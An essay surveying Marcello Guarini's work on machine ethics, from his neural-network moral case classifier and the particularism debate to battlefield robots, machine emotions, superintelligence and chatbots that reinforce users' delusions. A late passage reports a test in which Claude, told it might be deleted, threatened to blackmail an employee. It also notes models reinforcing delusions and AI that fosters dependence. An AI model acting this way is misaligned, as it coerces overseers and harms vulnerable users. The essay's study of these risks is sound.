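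Guarini infers that the network weighs the same features twice, first in the hidden units, where freedom from the burden outweighs killing and so puts the case near the permissible ones, and again at the output, where killing outweighs freedom. But on the first component, the case already falls on the impermissible side, so whether freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units depends on the measure used.

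His argument against indivisible wholes holds for this network, but its bearing on the wider dispute is less clear. Guarini wrote the cases and chose the labels, and features such as revenge and self-defence probably each favour the same verdict in almost every case. Subcase training then taught the network what difference each phrase made, and may even have given it a target for "Jill kills Jack" before the longer cases. A network with hidden units can equally learn a pattern in which a feature's effect reverses depending on the other features, such as "permissible if exactly one of A and B is present". A harder test would use cases like Dancy's borrowed book, in which a familiar reason no longer applies. Guarini also analysed only one trained network, and another that started from different weights might arrange the same cases differently.

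### Standards short enough to reason with

None of this supports total standards, which have no exceptions. Guarini defends a weak kind of contributory standard. On a strong version, a feature always counts in the same direction and by the same amount, so judging an act means adding up the contributions of its features. On his version, the direction stays the same, but amplifiers can increase the amount and attenuators can reduce it. Planning may make a bank robber's killings worse, for example, but in a just war of self-defence it may make the killing less bad by keeping it within limits. Enablers and disablers determine whether a feature counts at all. If circumstances make it impossible to keep a promise, breaking it may not count against you.

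A standard of this kind can guide people only if they can reason with it. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini gives a key role to surveyable standards, those short and simple enough to serve as premises in practical reasoning. He argues that a contributory standard can remain usable even if its list of amplifiers and attenuators is endless, because they never change its direction. If the list of enablers and disablers were endless, nobody could state when the feature counts, so even a true and complete description of the conditions would be useless for deciding what to do.

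Dancy objects that we cannot find out what a feature contributes by itself. If we isolate promise-keeping from everything else relevant, we also remove the conditions that make it count. Guarini replies that we should set aside only the other contributing features and keep the enabling conditions. He admits that this works only if the contributing features don't enable or disable one another. That is a large concession, because in Dancy's own example the theft of a library book both cancels the reason to return it to the thief and gives a reason to return it to the library.

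### Guarini against Dancy's holism

Dancy distinguishes extreme holism, the view that a feature has no direction outside a context, from the moderate holism he accepts. In moderate holism, a feature can have a default direction that the context may reverse or cancel. Guarini adds ultra holism, the view that only whole cases count. He argues that under ultra holism, no cases could be more alike than others. Each case would be equally far from every other, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, so a learner would have no basis for judging a new case.

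He poses a dilemma for extreme holism. Suppose someone has learned what lying contributes in one case and what kindness contributes in another, and now meets a case that involves both. If she carries over what she learned, she is relying on default directions and is therefore a moderate holist. If she doesn't, she must store a separate verdict for each combination and can't judge new ones.

The dilemma leaves out the case of someone who has learned that acts are permissible when exactly one of two features is present. She can judge new cases, although neither feature counts by default for or against an act. But she still relies on a general pattern, so the example gives particularists little support. Guarini's argument shows that learning needs some kind of generality, but not that it must consist of default reasons.

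Moderate holism is much closer to Guarini's own view, and his objection to it is narrower. On Dancy's test, a default reason needs explaining only when it fails to count in its usual way. Guarini imagines people in a cave whose only exit is blocked by a large man. In one version they can escape only by killing him, in another by wounding him gravely, and in another by asking him to make an effort. Morally, the killing is more like the wounding than like the request. Guarini thinks this is because killing still counts against the act, even if saving everyone outweighs it. But his colleagues often press him to explain why killing still counts, so a reason can need explaining even when it counts in its usual way.

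Dancy could answer that his test concerns why something is a reason, and that persuading people who have overlooked that reason is a different task. The cave case does not refute moderate holism itself, since a moderate holist can agree that killing still counts against an act there, as it does by default.

Guarini places these views on a scale of what he calls nonlocality, the degree to which a feature's contribution depends on other features. Reasons with a fixed weight are at one end, ultra holism is at the other, and his weak contributory standards are in between. In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), he had already argued for a middle position in which neither principles nor cases have priority.

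In the Topoi paper, Guarini also suggests that the mathematics of a state space might show that some features have strong tendencies, and that nobody could master the space without them, although the conditions on those tendencies are too many to list in words. Generalists would then be right that moral judgement needs generality, and particularists would be right that no usable list of principles captures it. Aristotle, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* treats as a forefather of particularism, thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part. Guarini proposes that mathematics might describe such tendencies when ordinary language cannot. He has not shown that human moral reasoning works this way, and sees no reason to think that his own small network does. The suggestion is still valuable because nearly everyone in the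 dispute had assumed that a moral generality must take the form of a sentence.

### Order effects

Another weakness of a network that processes a case phrase by phrase is that presenting the same facts in a different order can leave its hidden units in a different state, and so lead to a different verdict. *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko 2016) compared a network subject to these order effects with one that was not. The order-sensitive network had advantages in learning and in coping with noise. The mechanism may therefore be worth having even though the order effects are undesirable, which might help explain why people's moral judgements also depend on order. Still, if the same facts receive opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong, and neither particularists nor generalists think that the order in which the facts are presented is a moral reason.

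### Reception and later systems

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 49 papers on 48 systems and classed only two systems as purely particularist, Guarini's 2006 network and one from 1994. The label fits his method, since the network learned from cases and had no stated moral rules, but not his conclusion that particularists may underestimate principles. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that a particularist machine would need to be trained on every possible case, which is impossible, or to extrapolate without generalising, which they call highly challenging. If Guarini is right about extreme holism, extrapolating without generalising is impossible too.

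Howard and Muntean cite Guarini as a predecessor for the idea that moral machines should learn patterns from data instead of following rules. Their proposed agent combines neural networks with evolutionary computation, in which a program varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* describes a related design that learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. Howard and Muntean say their model illustrates particularism and a form of virtue ethics, so they draw a more particularist lesson from learning machines than Guarini did.

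Later systems that use language models are not limited to a few fixed phrases. Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements and responds to descriptions of acts in ordinary English. *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, cites a reported accuracy of up to 92.1 per cent but describes the system as very easy to break.

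The psychologist Joseph Austerweil got inconsistent answers from Delphi with three questions, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* He asked whether he should kill one person to save one, 100 or 101 others. Delphi answered no for one, yes for 100 and no for 101. His questions work like the contrasting cases in Guarini's 2006 study, and they reveal a fault that an accuracy score can hide. If saving 100 people outweighs a killing, saving 101 should too, so no plausible contributory standard fits all three answers.

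In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues published *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement through the Delphi Experiment*, a journal version of the Delphi research. They describe the system as predicting the moral judgements of US participants and acknowledge its biases and limited cultural awareness. They also explore a hybrid that adds explicit moral principles to the learned judgements. Guarini's 2006 argument about reclassification would support this combination.

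## Duty, blame and emotion in machines

### Robots among civilians

Guarini gave his Moral Case Classifier the facts of each case, so the network only had to judge the act. In their 2012 chapter, *Robotic Warfare*, Guarini and Bello took up the problem of a robot at war, which has to work out the facts for itself.

When two uniformed armies face each other with nobody else nearby, a robot can treat everyone on the far side as a combatant. In a counterinsurgency, fighters blend in with civilians, and soldiers have to quickly judge people's mental states from their behaviour, according to the account of Guarini and Bello's *Robot Ethics* chapter in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. They argue that telling fighters from civilians often means working out what someone intends. People can do this partly by imagining how they would feel in the other person's place, but a system without emotions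 can't use that method.

Human Rights Watch used this argument against fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012). It gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot might see one person running towards it and two others with guns. Human Rights Watch holds that only a soldier with emotions can understand someone else's emotional state. This is a stronger claim than the one it quotes from Guarini and Bello, who said only that a system without emotions cannot predict others from its own states. Such a system might still predict them from what it has learned about how frightened people behave.

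The contrast between the two kinds of battlefield is well founded. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that a robot would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and that even someone with a rifle may not be a combatant where men carry weapons as a point of honour. He accepts that identifying legitimate targets is much easier in anti-submarine warfare, for example, where there are few civilian targets.

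Sparrow also discusses a reply by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots should be compared with human soldiers. Soldiers also make mistakes, often out of fear or anger. Guarini and Bello identify something that a robot lacks, but this doesn't show that robots would kill more civilians than soldiers do. Human Rights Watch answers that emotions also restrain soldiers, who might hold fire when a child points a gun at them even if the law allowed them to shoot. Only evidence about how robots and soldiers behave could show whether an emotionless robot's lack of panic matters more than its lack of pity.

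Robots may also need to infer the intentions of the people who give them orders. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs cites Guarini and Bello and imagines a robot whose one moral rule is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator says the robot's sensor is faulty and the forbidden red tower is really green. A trusting robot knocks it down. If the designers instead make the robot disbelieve anyone who has given it a forbidden order, it becomes useless to an operator who had just forgotten whose tower was whose. In both versions the robot's ethics are perfect, but it fails because it misjudges people.

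### Duty and blame

Guarini (2012), in *Conative Dimensions of Machine Ethics*, defended a place for duty in machines. "Conative" means relating to motivation. Kant held that people experience morality as duty because their inclinations may conflict with what is right, while a perfectly good being would do what is right without feeling bound to. The philosopher Anthony Beavers argued that Kant's view of morality would not help the designers of sophisticated machines, who could discard the idea that duty involves internal conflict. Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, also described machine ethics as moving towards approaches that put behaviour ahead of inner states such as conscience.

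Guarini replies that some aspects of duty are worth keeping, without defending the details of Kant's theory. The paper's keywords include both conflict between desire and obligation and conflict between two obligations. Someone who wants to keep a lost wallet but ought to return it faces the first kind. A care robot with no desires could still face the second if it had to respect a patient's wish to be left alone and also make sure she took her medicine. Whichever it did, the other obligation would still matter, and the robot might owe her an apology or a later visit. This would fit Guarini's view that a reason can still count even when other reasons outweigh it.

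Beavers could answer that two competing goals in a program are not an inner struggle, and that an engineer can describe them without the word "duty". This is a fair point about duty in Kant's sense. It is weaker against Guarini's modest aim, because a machine that discarded the overridden obligation would behave worse than one that kept track of it.

If machines can have duties, people may be able to blame them for failing to fulfil those duties. Guarini's forthcoming *Blame, Responsibility, and Agency* has the subtitle "a Meditation on Possible Moral Statuses for AI Entities", according to the University of Windsor. The full title links blame to the moral status of AI, but does not indicate which of the possible statuses he accepts. Blame is a practical problem for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself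 could be held responsible if such a weapon unlawfully killed civilians, and found none of these options satisfactory.

### Emotions that depend on understanding

The University of Windsor also lists Guarini's "When Machines Make Humans Feel: Emotion, Intelligence, and the Ethics of AI" as a 2026 article in the *Journal of Superintelligence*. A preprint on the same subject, *… But People Will Never Forget How You Made Them Feel* (2026), appeared in July under the initials "M.G.". It is probably a version of that article, since the initials and theme match and MDPI both publishes the journal and supports the preprint server, but this is unconfirmed. The journal's *Volume 1, Issue 1* (2026) doesn't settle the question, because it lists only an editorial and a paper on energy pricing, both from before the preprint.

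Guarini starts from the old idea that many emotions depend on understanding. In his example, Jasmine and Habib have been dating for three months, and he invites her and her three-year-old daughter, Mary, to dinner. Jasmine knows that Habib dislikes cooking, so she feels deeply grateful when she sees a meal of several courses and a pile of clean pots. Mary sees the same things but doesn't feel grateful, because she doesn't understand how much work the dinner took or that the work is harder for someone who doesn't enjoy it. Children seem to begin to understand gratitude only at about four or five.

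Some emotions are about other emotions. Jasmine gets frustrated with her word processor, then angry with herself for being frustrated, then disappointed that she got angry. Habib has panic attacks when he speaks in public and has just learned that his new job requires it. M.G. stacks the feelings that follow:

1. Habib expects to be anxious when he speaks.
2. He is anxious now about that future anxiety.
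3. His therapist is concerned about his present anxiety.
4. Jasmine is pleased that the therapist is concerned.

To suffer as Habib does, a person must know that he will still exist later, predict when he will have certain feelings, and judge how they will affect him. A less intelligent being would not suffer this way. But the four levels of emotion are spread across three people, and Habib has only two. Jasmine's trouble with her word processor is better evidence that one mind can have several levels of emotion, since she has three.

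### Two kinds of superintelligence

M.G. uses "superintelligence" to mean intelligence that exceeds that of the most capable humans in nearly every respect. It need not be conscious. A conscious superintelligence with emotions might be as far beyond us emotionally as Jasmine is beyond Mary. If it became caught in emotions about emotions many levels deep, we might be as little help to it as Mary would be to her mother after a break-up. Since emotions also motivate actions, we might not be able to predict what it would do.

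One could object that very high levels of emotion might never develop because they would serve no purpose. Guarini replies that emotions can arise as by-products, as Habib's anxiety about anxiety shows. Even simple emotions could be hard to understand in a being that reasoned far better than we do, because what makes someone angry or afraid depends on their beliefs about what caused what. The reply is sound but limited. Jasmine's case shows that some emotions require intelligence, but not that greater intelligence brings more of them, so the argument establishes that there is a risk but not how large it is.

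M.G. also considers several ways to make such a system safe:

- **A caring disposition.** Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested giving AI the attitude of a loving parent. But some parents smother their children, and a few make them ill in order to care for them. A system that earned reward for caring could learn to make people dependent on it without their noticing.
- **Supervision by weaker systems.** Burns and colleagues pioneered the use of a less capable AI to align a more capable one, that is, to make its behaviour fit human aims. The method might be adapted to steer a system away from self-destructive emotions, but it may not work on whatever design produces consciousness.
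- **Enhancing humans first.** People who made themselves superintelligent might be able to follow the machine's emotions, but they could become unstable in equally unpredictable ways. Slow development of both together might avoid this, at the price of new social and political problems.

M.G. defends concern for the feelings of beings cleverer than we are, which might seem overprotective given that parents also have children who outgrow them. M.G. answers that evolution gives us some reason to expect a human child to become a stable adult, since human beings descend from people resilient enough to survive and raise children. An engineered mind would have no such history. This is a good reason for uncertainty, but not for expecting the worst, because designers might also leave out weaknesses that evolution did not remove from humans.

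A non-conscious superintelligence could not suffer, but it could still manipulate people's emotions. Parents can manipulate small children into doing things without the children realising it. A system that recognised patterns in human emotion too complex for us to see could do the same to adults. A benevolent one might make an excellent therapist. M.G.'s worst case is an openly available system that sexual predators use to target children in many languages at once. This is the stronger part of the argument, because it doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious, and existing systems already provide some evidence for it.

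### Chatbots and mental illness

Today's language models may contain something that plays part of an emotion's role, even if, as many scholars think, they feel nothing. Guarini describes experiments in which Sofroniew and colleagues found activation patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and influence what the model does. When someone tells Claude that it may be deleted, the pattern for desperation becomes active and can lead to bad behaviour. In one test scenario, Claude threatened to blackmail an employee. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and do not claim that the model feels them.

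Guarini distinguishes having a functional emotion from merely representing one. A reader can understand a sentence saying that Jasmine is pleased without being pleased, and a model might too. Street and colleagues gave GPT-4 stories and asked about mental states nested up to six deep, such as one character's belief about another's hope. It did as well as adults overall and better than them on the sixth level. This suggests that a system can understand emotions without having any, contrary to what Human Rights Watch supposed in 2012. But understanding a written story is much easier than understanding people on a crowded street where some are trying to deceive, so Guarini and Bello's worry about robots among civilians remains.

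OpenAI has reported that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users (roughly 560,000 people) show signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (roughly 1.2 million) show signs of suicidal intent. M.G. warns that the figures may be too high or too low, because ChatGPT is not a certified therapist and is judging from text. They also cover only one company. The percentages do not establish even a correlation, since they include no comparison with people who don't use chatbots. To show that chatbots cause these conditions, researchers would need a long controlled study of whether the same people would have been better off without chatbots.

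For M.G., though, a chatbot can do serious harm by making an existing illness worse, even if it didn't cause the illness. It would be no excuse that the people affected were already prone to delusions, just as it would be wrong to keep handing knives to someone prone to cutting themselves. Yeung and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that chatbots can do this. A clinician with experience of delusions designed the user's side of several long conversations, and the team ran them on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Models reinforced delusional beliefs and enabled harmful actions, creating what the team calls an "echo chamber of one". Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but every model had room to improve.

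No patients took part in the study, so it shows what chatbots will tell a deluded person but not how much sicker that person becomes. The differences between models are still useful evidence, because if one company's chatbot pushes back against delusions more than another's, the technology does not inevitably encourage them.

### Children, autonomy and regulation

M.G. is most concerned about children, the first generation to grow up with AI. When social media was new, many parents didn't know that other children were bullying theirs online, inside their own homes. A flattering chatbot that seems to be in love with a lonely teenager could do harm just as unnoticed. The proposals follow the regulation of cars, which covers both how manufacturers build them and how people drive them:

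- Schools would teach children what AI systems are, how to use them well and how they can do harm, much as adults teach children to look both ways before crossing a road.
- Companies would have to report cases in which a child or adolescent talks to an AI about suicide.
- Developers would build systems that encourage distressed users to seek help and do not feed their delusions.

M.G. admits that none of this is detailed enough yet. The reporting rule is the hardest to get right, because detection is unreliable and the signs are rare. Suppose that 0.15% of a million young users showed signs of suicidal intent, and that a detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. The detector would produce 1,350 correct reports and 9,985 false ones. Lawmakers would have to decide who receives the reports and who checks them. Otherwise, teenagers might stop confiding in anyone.

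The main objection in principle is that people have a right to run their own lives, even badly. Many countries allow adults to drink themselves to death. M.G. replies that the same countries ban drunk driving and the sale of alcohol to children. Protecting children now helps them become adults who can choose for themselves, and adults' freedom does not extend to seriously harming others. For competent adults who harm only themselves, M.G. relies more on friends and family, who may have a duty to say something.

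This answers the objection for children, but less completely for adults prone to delusions, whom M.G. also wants to protect. A shop can check a customer's age, but a company can't easily tell which adults are vulnerable, and safeguards that treated everyone as vulnerable would limit the freedom of people who aren't. A chatbot that only declines to agree with a delusion limits their freedom very little.

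Guarini rejects an excuse that parents, teachers and politicians might give, that the harm is not their doing because they didn't build these systems. He draws on a tradition from Leviticus and Plato's *Apology* to Martin Luther King that treats silence about wrongdoing as a kind of complicity.

### The cost of caution

As M.G. states it, the precautionary principle is that we should err on the side of caution when we have some reason to think something might cause serious harm but are not confident that it will. M.G. applies it to both kinds of superintelligence and to children's use of current chatbots.

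A serious objection is that these conditions are so easy to meet that they can also be used to argue against caution. M.G. expects non-conscious superintelligence to help discover cures for diseases. There is therefore some reason to think that delaying it would lead to many deaths, so by the same principle we should be cautious about delay. Arkin's defence of military robots has the same structure: if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, keeping them off the battlefield is itself dangerous. To decide, we have to compare how likely and how bad the harms on each side are, and the principle adds little to that comparison.

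M.G. answers a related argument, that AI is acceptable as long as it does more good than harm. If AI produces 100 units of benefit and 10 of harm, M.G. argues, even a utilitarian should want to reduce the harm. That is right when the safeguard takes away little of the benefit. Halving the harm without reducing the benefit raises the balance from 90 to 95, but if the safeguard also cuts the benefit to 80, the balance falls to 75. M.G. says that regulation should not stifle AI's potential, but offers no way to tell in advance whether a given rule will raise or lower the balance.

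A defender of precaution can add that some mistakes are permanent. People might never regain control of a superintelligence once they had lost it, whereas a delayed cure can still arrive, though too late for some. This supports extra caution about superintelligence if the danger is reasonably likely. Safeguards for children, such as chatbots that suggest getting help and lessons about AI, are easier to justify because they would have few downsides even if the danger proved smaller than M.G. fears.
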